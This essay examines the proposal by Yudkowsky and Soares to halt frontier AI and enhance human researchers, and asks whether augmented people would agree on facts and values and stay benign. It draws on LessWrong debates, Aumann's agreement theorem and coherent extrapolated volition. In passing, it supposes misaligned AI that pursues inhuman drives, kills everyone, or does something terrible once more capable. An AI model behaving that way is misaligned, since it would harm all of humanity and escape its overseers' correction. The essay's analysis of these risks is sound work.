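# Making alignment researchers smarter, and whether the plan assumes they will agree

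## The plan to stop AI and make researchers smarter

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. It matters most for superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task, because people would have little chance of correcting it. Nobody has built a superintelligence or knows how to align one.

Since 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that people at their present level of ability should stop trying to solve alignment. He proposes that governments first impose a halt, an enforced international stop to the development of more capable frontier AI. Scientists would then use the time for intelligence enhancement, which means raising people's problem-solving ability well beyond what it would otherwise be. Some of the enhanced people would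 take up alignment, and these augmented researchers would solve it before anyone built a superintelligence. Several writers close to MIRI hold similar views, and some of them call the enhancement part human intelligence amplification (HIA).

No method has yet produced an augmented researcher, so the plan rests on predictions. Most of the discussion is about whether enhancement would work and come in time. There is less discussion of whether augmented researchers would agree on the safety of an AI design, want the same things from a superintelligence, and keep an ordinary concern for everyone else.

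### The argument

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares explain the reasoning in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website that supplements their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think alignment is probably solvable, but they worry that human researchers who believe they have a solution are not much more likely to have one. They compare this to alchemy. Believing that you can turn lead into gold ought to feel different from knowing how (nuclear physicists can do it), yet the alchemists reliably mistook their belief for knowledge. Scientists still cling to pet theories until experiments force them to let go.

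Usually this does little harm, since an experimenter whose experiment fails loses some time and does better on the next attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a failed attempt at aligning a superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving no one to try again. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who worked at MIRI and now promotes enhancement, builds on this point in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He argues that people who merely want to build a powerful AI can learn from failed attempts, while people who need the first powerful AI to be safe have to rely on theory and foresight. He infers that extra brainpower helps the second group more.

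Benson-Tilsen also sets out the case against his own position in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). The most awkward possibility is that enhancement speeds up the wrong research. Exploratory work on new kinds of AI depends heavily on difficult ideas, so very clever people would accelerate it, and many of them might find it more attractive than alignment. Regulation depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, so it would gain less. This seems to strengthen the argument for putting the halt first, but a halt would be hardest to enforce on exploratory research, which needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation.

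The obvious alternative is to have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous. They add that nobody could train a system narrowly for the task, because there are no examples of right answers to train it on, and nobody could check whether its proposal was sound. Reed (2026) reports a different view from Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, that the AI companies' alignment plans might work, although compelling evidence for them is missing. This is much less pessimistic than the premise of the enhancement plan, and a reader who agrees with Irving has less reason to wait for smarter people.

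Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, made the sharper complaint that Yudkowsky had reinvented the companies' plan of handing alignment to a smarter successor, with enhanced humans as the successor. Others replied that making people smarter is a problem in biology, whereas the companies have to make clever machines decent. That reply depends on the assumption that the people being enhanced are already decent.

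### How the proposal developed

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. When a podcast host asked him the next day what such a pause was for, he said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that he hoped for something like human intelligence enhancement. He would therefore exempt AI built purely for biology from the moratorium. He did not expect genetically engineered people to arrive in time, and he described enhancement as one of several "Hail Mary" passes, including brain-scanner training to help people notice when they are rationalising.

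He later shortened the message to "back off and augment" in a LessWrong comment. When another user asked how augmented people would solve alignment, he replied that they could do it however they liked, once they no longer expected things to work that sometimes fail. He added that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment further.

MIRI as an organisation has been more reserved about enhancement. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the institute's policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and that technical research would likely take a lower priority. Enhancement appears only in the notes. One note reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should pursue cognitive enhancement, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment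 to the enhanced people. It adds that MIRI's staff differ in how much hope they place in this. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* described the aim as stopping frontier AI long enough "to find some realistic path forward", without committing to a particular path.

According to the strategy update, Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. So any reason he has for trusting augmented researchers cannot be that greater intelligence makes them more moral.

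Benson-Tilsen has done the most to work out the enhancement half of the plan. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he spent seven years at MIRI before deciding that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. He surveyed the candidate methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), and late that year founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing the genes of human embryos.

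Enhancement moved out of the notes with the book in 2025, though Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They present enhancement as the most promising of many options worth heavy investment after a shutdown. They write that readers who dislike the idea can still join them in stopping AI and argue about enhancement afterwards. A companion page on the If Anyone Builds It website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, asks biologists, funders and policymakers to get in touch. It adds that smarter people might help even if they couldn't solve alignment, by designing better treaties or by advancing medicine so quickly that the case for rushing to superhuman AI was no longer persuasive.

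Funding for this work has begun on a small scale. In *New cause area* (2026), published on March 1, Benson-Tilsen urged donors in the effective altruism movement to take up the subject, which he thought they had barely discussed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then opened a grant round of $2 million to $4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with a deadline of July 8. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), Benson-Tilsen, one of the round's advisers, listed the projects he hoped to see.

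### How much smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind people "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found computer science and game theory. They don't define a step. They use Einstein as their example because he worked out general relativity by thinking hard about rather little evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. People somewhat beyond him might catch themselves rationalising, and might get to where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". These people would still make plenty of mistakes, but would no longer be systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems.

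Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* defines strong enhancement as a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius or a genius to world class. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 15 points, so this is a gain of two to a little over three SDs. His 2024 overview sets a more ambitious end point, with many people 7 SDs above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach under a normal distribution. That would be an IQ of 205, far beyond what existing tests can measure.

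The supplement describes a gain in judgement, above all in knowing when one is wrong, whereas Benson-Tilsen proposes to raise IQ, because IQ is what researchers can measure. He concedes that IQ misses much of what matters, and that wisdom or sanity may be harder to increase. But he argues that if enough people have first-rate intellects, some of them should have the other qualities by luck. That might well supply a few good researchers, but somebody would still have to recognise them among the brilliant people who lacked those qualities.

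### The methods and the wait

Benson-Tilsen's preferred method is reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genes of future children. His case rests on a short calculation. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, and existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. A child whose score was 10 standard deviations above average would then have an expected IQ about 3.3 standard deviations above average, a gain of 50 points.

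Clinics can already test a couple's embryos and let them choose, but Mother Jones cites a 2019 calculation that picking the best of five would add only 2.5 IQ points on average. Reaching 10 SDs would take many edits to one genome, or repeated rounds of selection among cells in a dish. Nobody has ever had a genetic score that extreme, so the estimate of a 50-point gain extends a pattern seen among ordinary people far beyond the observed range. Even if the pattern held, the child of average parents would reach about 150. Reaching 205 would require exceptional parents, better genetic scores, or both.

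According to Benson-Tilsen, the main technical obstacle is that biologists do not fully know how to give an engineered cell the chemical (epigenetic) markings that an embryo needs to develop normally. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia also prohibit editing embryos for reproduction. Some outsiders doubt that the science is close. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who writes about reproductive technology, says in Paul Froelich: Uncensored's *The Billionaire Broligarchs Want to Live Forever* (2026) that "You can not edit genes for intelligence." Even if every obstacle were removed now, the children would need 15 to 20 years to grow up, so their first contributions would come in the 2040s.

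The other methods would work on people who are already adults, or on copies of them:

- Adult gene editing would insert favourable variants into the brain cells of a living person. Many of the relevant genes do their work in childhood, and the edits would miss many cells, so Benson-Tilsen puts an optimistic ceiling at 2 to 3 SDs.
- Brain implants would link distant regions of one brain, or two people's brains, through electrodes. Current devices provide fewer than 10,000 connections, he estimates, and a large effect within one brain would probably need more than a million. Electrodes also tend to kill the neurons around them.
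- Brain emulation, or uploading, would scan a brain and run it as software, which engineers could then speed up and improve. Nobody understands the slower processes inside neurons well enough to do this.

Benson-Tilsen expects adult enhancement to take decades without a very large research programme, even though nobody has to wait for a child to grow up. Each experiment might last months or years, and there is no equivalent of the genetic data that millions of living people already provide. A comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2* does allow that implants could in theory be much faster than reprogenetics. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation, or uploading, would take longer than reprogenetics. He also considers it the most dangerous route, because a half-finished emulation could be a breakthrough in AI and the copy's values might be distorted. This makes it odd that MIRI chose uploading in 2024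 to illustrate what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted.

All these waits are long by the standards of AI forecasts. In the interview Reed describes, Irving thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They write that it cannot run alongside AI development, because augmented researchers would need years or decades more after the enhancement had worked.

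The halt would therefore have to be very durable. If, for illustration, it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, about long enough for one generation of children to grow up, and a 13% chance of lasting 40. Benson-Tilsen uses similar arithmetic to argue for hurrying. If unaligned AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 lowers the total risk by about five percentage points.

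## What the proposals say about agreement and good character

If the halt lasts long enough and some method of enhancement works, the plan then depends on what the augmented researchers do. They could make it fail in three ways.

Enhanced researchers might disagree on facts, meaning questions with a true answer, such as whether an AI design is safe. They might also disagree on values. Even if everyone accepted that a design was safe, some could want a superintelligence to pursue one goal and some another. Or they might not stay benign, meaning they could lose their ordinary human concern for others or their restraint in using power. Researchers who agreed about everything could still stop being benign, and their agreement would make them more dangerous.

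None of the proposals separates these assumptions or lists which ones it depends on. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue explicitly that augmented people would stay benign, and their hopes for better judgement imply a good deal of agreement on facts. They say almost nothing about agreement on values.

### Why augmented people might stay benign

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI systems don't. They mean that the cleverest people have the same basic wish to help and cooperate as everyone else. They expect this to survive enhancement, because an augmented person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us. An AI has very different motives even when it has been trained to sound human, which makes it hard for people to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares think neither problem is likely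 with modestly smarter humans.

This argument depends only on enhancement leaving people's existing motives undamaged. It does not assume that intelligence makes anyone good, so it is consistent with Yudkowsky's rejection of that idea.

The argument is also about fairly small changes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that augmented researchers would only have to become clever enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. They would not have to keep their mental integrity while growing into minds millions of times larger. But nobody knows how clever is clever enough. If a group still finds the problem too hard, Yudkowsky advises augmenting further, and each step would make the comparison with ordinary people less reassuring.

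The risk of damage depends on the method. In his 2024 overview, Benson-Tilsen fears that brain emulation would distort a person's values, which he calls "value drift". He reasons that the structures beneath the cortex have the most to do with values but are more varied than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take much more work. Engineers would then fill the gaps in the model with whatever seemed to work, and the copy would lack some of the shaping that a normal childhood provides. The other methods start with a normal human brain and modify it. He would still stop at 7 SDs above average, because he thinks further changes to the process that creates humans would be an unnecessary risk.

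The claim about the smartest humans is the weak point, because it describes people within the existing range of intelligence and the plan is to go beyond that range. Ordinary human motives also include ambition and favouritism, so a person can have all the usual human feelings and still be a bad choice to put in charge of a superintelligence. One critic, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, argued that anyone terrified of machines smarter than people should also be uncomfortable with 300-IQ humans who had "normal status drives and animal instincts". An IQ of 300 is far higher than the plan requires, but the complaint applies in a milder form to any large enhancement.

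### The safeguards

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this to some extent. The If Anyone Builds It supplement allows that there may be a human alignment problem "in the weak sense". Any group effort can run into principal-agent problems, in which people who are supposed to act for someone else follow their own interests, and these matter far more when the group is creating a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problems to be tractable under three conditions:

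- The people start out visibly altruistic and charitable.
- Their intelligence increases only slowly.
- They work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

They call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They claim only that preventing one would be more feasible than having companies grow AI systems with incomprehensible minds and inhuman drives, which is a low bar because they expect those systems to kill everyone.

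The conditions also imply that being human isn't enough, since otherwise there would be no reason to look for altruists. So Yudkowsky and Soares are defending the claim that carefully chosen people in a carefully designed institution would stay benign. They don't describe the institution, or say who would appoint the researchers and who could dismiss them.

Choosing altruists is hardest with reprogenetics, the method that Benson-Tilsen considers most likely to work. It can benefit only future children, as he notes in *SFF's HSEE grant round*, and no one can judge an embryo's altruism from its past behavior. Parents might try to choose genes for character as well as intelligence. One LessWrong commenter whose company works on gene editing suggested that editing could reduce the most sociopathic tendencies a little, but added that the genes behind personality interact in complicated ways, so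 researchers would need larger samples to find them. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen excludes kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness from what he means by enhancement. He thinks it might be good to give people tools to influence such traits in themselves, but he worries about coercion.

Slow enhancement has a similar problem. Doctors could turn up a brain implant gradually and stop if the patient's friends noticed a change for the worse. But a child whose parents chose her genes gets the whole change at once, so going slowly would mean waiting to see how each generation turned out. If, for illustration, each generation gained 2 SDs and took 20 years to grow up, reaching 7 SDs would take four generations, or 80 years. A halt with the same 5% yearly chance of collapse as before would have less than a 2% chance of lasting that long.

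*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about brain-computer interfaces, takes the choice of whom to enhance more seriously. Its author hopes to enhance living adults much further than Yudkowsky and Soares do. The post proposes looking for people with long careers spent helping others, skill at introspection, good reports from close friends and relatives, and physical signs of empathy. It also suggests enhancing people in cohorts, since a single superintelligent human might develop in a strange direction because of a personal quirk or a lack of company.

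The author's main hope is introspection. People can observe their own motives and steer them, and the author expects augmented people to do this better because they would understand more neuroscience and psychology. The author admits that the average person is currently bad at keeping stable values, for example when they have just gained power.

It also usefully sorts the dangers by whether the person would remain capable. Some failures would disable the person, as with an epilepsy patient who neglected her obligations to keep pressing a button that stimulated an erotic circuit in her brain. These are less worrying because someone in that state will not take over the world. Losing empathy for outsiders is more worrying because it would leave the person fully capable, and most people already have some tendency towards it.

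A commenter replied that kindness was the wrong thing to select for, or at least not sufficient. The commenter would look for people who had kept promises to their own disadvantage and without expecting a reward. Kindness without a specific commitment to the people who now exist might turn into a general wish to maximise welfare, and a superintelligence could perhaps produce more welfare by killing everyone and using their atoms for something else. The author doubted that a kind mind would do this, but accepted that commitment mattered and admitted they had no principled way to select for it. The author could name only one good candidate, Yudkowsky, while the plan calls for a large number of researchers.

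Ambitious people would also try to game any test. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, the LessWrong essay that prompted Yudkowsky's "back off and augment" comment, touches on this while discussing an analogy between training AI and breeding animals. It says that people might learn to game the measures used in breeding, but also that breeding friendly humans might be much easier than aligning an AI. Candidates for enhancement would have an obvious reason to appear altruistic, and enhancement would make the successful ones much better at appearing so.

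### Enhancing a few people or everyone

The supplement describes "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". By contrast, Benson-Tilsen assumes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that anyone who wants enhancement will be able to have it, and he rules out the defence that only morally good people would receive it.

Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting access to enhancement would be largely infeasible and also ethically fraught, since there is a strong moral case for sharing it and withholding it would justifiably cause a lot of conflict. This applies especially to reprogenetics, because companies already sell embryo screening to parents who want to reduce their children's risk of disease. It would be hard to tell those parents that they may use the technology for health but must pass a character test to use it for intelligence. He also considers open access a stricter test of his position.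 If enhancement would reduce the risk from AI even when anybody can have it, the case for pursuing it is stronger.

Open access removes the safeguard of enhancing only altruists, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it provides another. He argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that societies usually work by having a strong moral majority regulate people who deviate from it. If only a few people have access to a powerful technology, deviants might capture it, or the people with access might start to deviate. If everyone has access, the majority becomes better at regulating too. This is an argument against the crack team, although Benson-Tilsen doesn't present it as one, because nobody outside the team would be able to keep up with its members, however altruistic they were at the start.

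Which arrangement is safer depends on how many bad actors it takes to cause a disaster. Majorities control tax evasion tolerably well, in that enough people pay. But if a single unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, the majority has to stop every group that might build one, including small groups doing theoretical work on ordinary computers. I expect the selected team to look safer in theory in that case, though open access is probably closer to what would actually happen.

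As a partial compromise, society could let everyone use enhancement, wait until the children have grown up and have a record to judge, and then choose the altruistic ones to work on superintelligence. But the halt would still have to hold against the augmented people outside the institution, including those it had turned down.

Access would also be limited at first, even if no one intended it. Benson-Tilsen expects society to have a strong claim to equal access only after the expensive early stages of development. Until then, the users would be people who could pay and were willing to ignore the objections. His list of possible harms includes the chance that such people would be unusually reckless or overconfident, though he says he doesn't believe everything on the list. So the first augmented adults might be neither chosen for their altruism nor typical of the public.

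### Agreement on facts

Yudkowsky and Soares never say that augmented researchers would agree with each other. But if these researchers succeeded whenever they expected to, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they would have to agree to some extent. One researcher could not expect a design to work while another expected it to fail, because one of them would be wrong. They could still differ in how often they felt confident enough to predict an outcome.

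The supplement's more modest hope, an end to systematic overconfidence and underconfidence, amounts to calibration. About 90% of the things a calibrated person calls 90% likely turn out to be true. Calibrated people can still disagree a great deal. Suppose that 60 out of 100 AI designs are safe. Alice can't tell them apart, so she gives each one a 60% chance of being safe, and she is perfectly calibrated. Bob has a test that divides the designs into two groups of 50, one with 45 safe designs and the other with 15. He gives each design in the first group a 90% chance of being safe and each design in the second a 30% chance. Bob is perfectly calibrated too, but he disagrees with Alice about every design.

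Alice could adopt Bob's figures if she understood and trusted his test. Good calibration isn't enough for this, because she also has to recognise that he knows something she doesn't. Yudkowsky's advice to "wait and augment harder" doesn't address this problem either. He speaks to a group as if it had one opinion about whether it was ready.

One LessWrong commenter wondered whether organisations could deal with over-optimism without enhancing anyone, by insisting on being very certain before they acted. Such a rule would also help augmented researchers, because they could wait when they disagreed. It would only work if the most confident researchers were willing to follow it.

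Benson-Tilsen relies more openly on agreement about a fact, though a different one. He expects many augmented people to work out independently that alignment is very hard and that misaligned AI is lethal. He writes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that AI researchers can currently dismiss warnings from other clever people by saying those people don't understand the technology. This would be harder if many people who were obviously smarter and better informed almost all gave the same warning. He calls this "Proof by Intimidation", and it fails if the smarter people are divided.

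Benson-Tilsen argues that people easily deceive themselves about dangers that seem abstract and distant, but find it much harder when the dangers seem concrete and near. Understanding a danger makes it seem more concrete and near. A virus is invisible, but anyone who knows how HIV spreads would recoil from a needle that had just been in an infected person's arm. He hopes that smarter AI researchers would come to feel the same way about their own work, though he accepts that very smart people can still talk themselves into falsehoods.

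A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought that the evidence already pointed the other way. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and said that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. In the commenter's view, one could say ten years ago that these people had never thought about the risk, but not now. The commenter concluded that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Others in the discussion thought 11 million was too high, but a lower figure would make little difference to the argument.

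This counts against the idea that intelligence alone leads people to the same conclusion and makes them act on it. It isn't decisive, because some of those people may accept that AI is dangerous but prefer to work on something else, and the plan involves people much further from the average. The augmented researchers would also eventually have to agree that one particular design was safe, which is harder than agreeing that AI is dangerous.

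### Agreement on values

When Yudkowsky proposed to "back off and augment", one LessWrong user asked why augmented people would pay attention to the opinions or desires of anyone who came before them. The user also asked whether the idea was simply to leave everything to the augmented people.

Other commenters presumed that humans are already aligned. One argued that a system can produce good results without actually caring about people. This commenter thought current AI may be like this, and might do something terrible once it became more capable. Humans do care, at least somewhat, and the commenter expected them to keep caring unless enhancement radically rearranged the brain.

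This reasonably answers the fear that augmented people would become indifferent to everyone else, but it doesn't help if they care about others and still disagree. One researcher might want a superintelligence to abolish disease and poverty as fast as possible, while another might want it to prevent anyone from building a second superintelligence and otherwise leave people alone. Both could be kind and honest, and neither would be making a factual mistake.

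An institution would have few ways to deal with such a dispute. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that society accepts ways of controlling AI that it would not accept for people. Developers can retrain a model whose goals they dislike, but nobody could do that to an augmented researcher.

The If Anyone Builds It supplement refers to superintelligences that are "truly aligned and stable" without saying whose wishes they would follow. Its discussion of incentives doesn't settle this. A principal-agent problem assumes a principal who wants something reasonably definite, as shareholders want profits. Good incentives might lead the researchers to pursue the goal they were given, but someone would still have to choose that goal, and humanity has no equivalent of a company's board to do so.

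Benson-Tilsen comes closer to addressing disagreement. He evidently doesn't expect unanimity, because his moral majority would have no one to regulate if everybody agreed. Still, he sometimes writes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* as though everyone wanted the same things, as when he says that "our values" point at narrow targets. He also thinks that values depend on understanding, and that smarter people would have better opinions about what is moral. This might bring people closer together, though he doesn't claim that it would. He doesn't treat unity as purely good either, since one of the harms he lists is an augmented community whose members think too much alike to catch each other's mistakes.

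*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* reduces the agreement needed. Its author wants augmented people to carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from unaligned AI, and then to protect a "long reflection", in which humanity takes its time to decide what it wants. The researchers would only have to agree to postpone choosing a goal. The author recognises that even this can't be entirely neutral. A generation that grew up without war would value many things differently from people who had lived through one, so whoever set the conditions for the reflection would influence its result.

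Having only one researcher would also avoid disagreement. A LessWrong commenter thought that a single person 7 standard deviations above average would probably be enough to put humanity on a path to success. But everyone else would then depend on that person's character. The person might also not want the job, and another comment in the discussion objected to coercion. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a large number of researchers working for years or decades, so they can't avoid disagreement this way.

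Another commenter suggested that very intelligent people might think deeply, change their values, conclude that they could never persuade anyone less intelligent, and resort to deception. The commenter from the gene-editing company replied that settling such philosophical questions first was neither realistic nor necessary, and planned to leave them to the next generation. Yudkowsky and Soares are less blunt, but they also leave these questions open.

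| Assumption | Who relies on it, and how heavily | What would break the plan if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on facts | If Anyone Builds It: heavily, but only by implication. *HIA and X-risk part 1*: heavily, for the hope that smarter people would warn others off AI. | Some researchers build a design that others correctly believe to be unsafe. |
| Agreement on values | If Anyone Builds It: unclear, since it does not say who chooses the goal. *HIA and X-risk part 1*: moderately, since it needs a moral majority. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*: lightly, since it needs agreement only to postpone the choice. | The researchers learn how to align a superintelligence, then compete to decide what it should do. |
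| Staying benign | If Anyone Builds It and *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*: very heavily, for selected people. *HIA and X-risk part 1*: less heavily for each individual, since the majority is supposed to restrain the rest. | The researchers solve alignment and use the result to take power for themselves. |

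## Theory: would people who know more and think faster agree?

In the earlier example, Alice and Bob were both perfectly calibrated, but they disagreed about every AI design because Bob had a test that Alice lacked. A well-known theorem shows that, under certain conditions, two such people can't keep disagreeing once they compare opinions, even if they never show each other their evidence. This theorem is the best theoretical reason to expect augmented researchers to agree on facts, because they would probably come closer to its ideal reasoners than anyone now alive.

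### Aumann's agreement theorem

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. For example, two people who watch an accident together, and see each other watching, have common knowledge of it.

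Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same priors must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge.

He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Two people start out regarding every possible bias as equally likely, so after seeing h heads in n tosses, each should put the chance of heads on the next toss at (h + 1)/(n + 2). Each then tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and estimates 2/3, while the other gets tails and estimates 1/3. When they tell each other these estimates, each can infer what the other saw. Both then know about one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

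Agreement takes longer if they know less about each other. Suppose each person tosses the coin four times, without knowing how many tosses the other had. One gets three heads and the other gets one, so their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3. But either estimate could have come from one toss, or four, or more, so neither person can tell how much weight the other's estimate deserves. Both would revise their estimates somewhat and announce new ones, which would reveal a little more. The theorem implies that they would keep doing this until their estimates matched.

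To prove the theorem, let P be the set of all possibilities consistent with Alice and Bob's common knowledge. Alice's private evidence divides P into cells, and she must give the event the same probability, q₁, in every cell, because otherwise her probability would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given P is a weighted average of the probabilities in these cells, so it is also q₁. Bob's evidence divides P into different cells, but the same reasoning shows that the probability given P is q₂. Since Alice and Bob have the same prior, they must give the event the same probability given P, so q₁ = q₂.

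The theorem fails if the two people know each other's opinions without having common knowledge of them. Aumann's example has four equally likely possibilities, which can stand for four types of AI design, with types 1 and 4 being safe. Alice's test shows whether a design is one of types 1 and 2 or one of types 3 and 4. Bob's test shows only whether it is type 4. The actual design is type 1, so Alice gives it a 1/2 chance of being safe and Bob gives it 1/3.

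Alice can work out that Bob would say 1/3 whether the design is type 1 or type 2, and Bob can work out that Alice would say 1/2 whatever her result, because each of her pairs contains one safe type. They still disagree because Bob can't rule out type 3, and if the design were type 3, Alice would not know whether his test had detected type 4.

A short conversation fixes this. Alice learns nothing new when Bob says "one third", so she repeats her "one half". But if the design had been type 3, Bob's answer would have ruled out type 4 for her, and her estimate would have dropped to zero. Because it didn't, Bob can rule out type 3, and he moves to one half as well, without either of them having described a test result.

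### Why real researchers keep disagreeing

In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". They add that Aumann's result needs many strong assumptions. Researchers who want to build a superintelligence would have trouble meeting several of these assumptions.

Common priors are the biggest difficulty. Suppose Carol and Dan are testing a family of AI designs. Carol initially expects 90% of the designs to pass, and gives this expectation as much weight as ten test results. Dan gives the same weight to an expectation of 10%. They then watch ten tests together, and five designs pass. Carol now expects 70% of designs to pass and Dan expects 30%. They still disagree widely, even though they have seen the same evidence, reasoned correctly and told each other everything. After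 1,000 tests with 500 passes, both would be within half a percentage point of 50%.

Evidence therefore leads people to agree when there is plenty of it. But the case for enhancement starts from the claim that nobody gets a second attempt at aligning a superintelligence, so researchers couldn't run 1,000 tests on one. They could test weaker systems, but they would have to judge how well the results carried over to a much more powerful one, and their priors would strongly influence that judgement.

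Whether rational people can have different priors is controversial. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they can't, and that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for differing. Aumann noted that his own theorem might count against this view, since some people respect each other's opinions and still disagree heartily. He did not think this was conclusive, because people can respect each other's intelligence while suspecting each other of systematic biases, such as a tendency to ignore unpleasant information.

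Enhancement could help with biases of this kind. If augmented researchers could catch themselves rationalising, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, and knew their colleagues could too, they would have less reason to dismiss each other's conclusions. It is much less clear that enhancement would give them the same priors. A cleverer Carol would update more accurately, but she would still have started at 90%.

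Even a shared prior doesn't guarantee agreement. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. The two people must have common knowledge:

- of which prior they share
- that each of them updates on evidence by the standard rule of probability
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it
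- that each of them updates only on true propositions.

Lederman gives examples in which weakening any one of these lets the disagreement persist. The people in his examples have a common prior, update correctly and learn only truths, but they aren't certain enough about each other. He thinks real cases are easy to find. Scientists trained in the same way may exchange views in person and in print for decades and still differ in how confident they are in a theory, and jurors may debate a verdict sincerely and still divide. He does not think these people are irrational.

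This matters for a plan that improves researchers one at a time, because each could become an excellent reasoner and still be unsure how the others reason, especially if some had brain implants and others had edited genomes. They would have to become very good at understanding both AI and each other.

To reach agreement, people would also have to be honest with each other. In Aumann's account, opinions become common knowledge when people tell each other what they think and trust each other. A researcher who badly wanted a project to go ahead might claim to be 95% confident in its safety while being only 70% confident, and colleagues who knew this motive would discount the claim. So a disagreement about values can prevent people from agreeing on facts when they otherwise could have.

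The theorem applies to the probability of an event, such as a design turning out to be safe, and not to values. People who agree on a probability can still want different outcomes, as two chess players do when they agree on the chance that White will win.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), almost twenty years before he called for a halt. The AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had developed further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed.

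Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his decision without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would have wanted is "volition." Fred's volition is easy to work out because he lacks only one fact. It would be much harder to work out what a hunter-gatherer would want the code of a superintelligence to look like, because he would first need years of education, which could change him in many ways.

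Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute in advance.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A person may be certain not to want a banana if he has one, and certain to complain if he hasn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

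Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle in those wishes and no strong disagreement against them. It isn't a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one. He imagined an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons no one alive today could understand. That would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the AI wrongly prevents something, people can usually do it later, but a future it wrongly imposes may be very hard to escape.

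If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt would have to fail visibly and safely. The AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or carry out a controlled shutdown, rather than guess.

Yudkowsky revised part of this within days and left the change of mind in the final text. He had begun to worry that requiring broad agreement would make it too hard to replace a poor first version of the system, because people would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising. He demoted the rules about coherence, including the preference for "no", to features that humanity might choose for itself later, but he kept the fail-safe. When readers asked how the AI would force people's wishes to agree, he answered that it wouldn't. He said one possible result was that humanity didn't want anything in this sense, and that forcing a confident answer out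 of an inadequate procedure was "a huge no-no".

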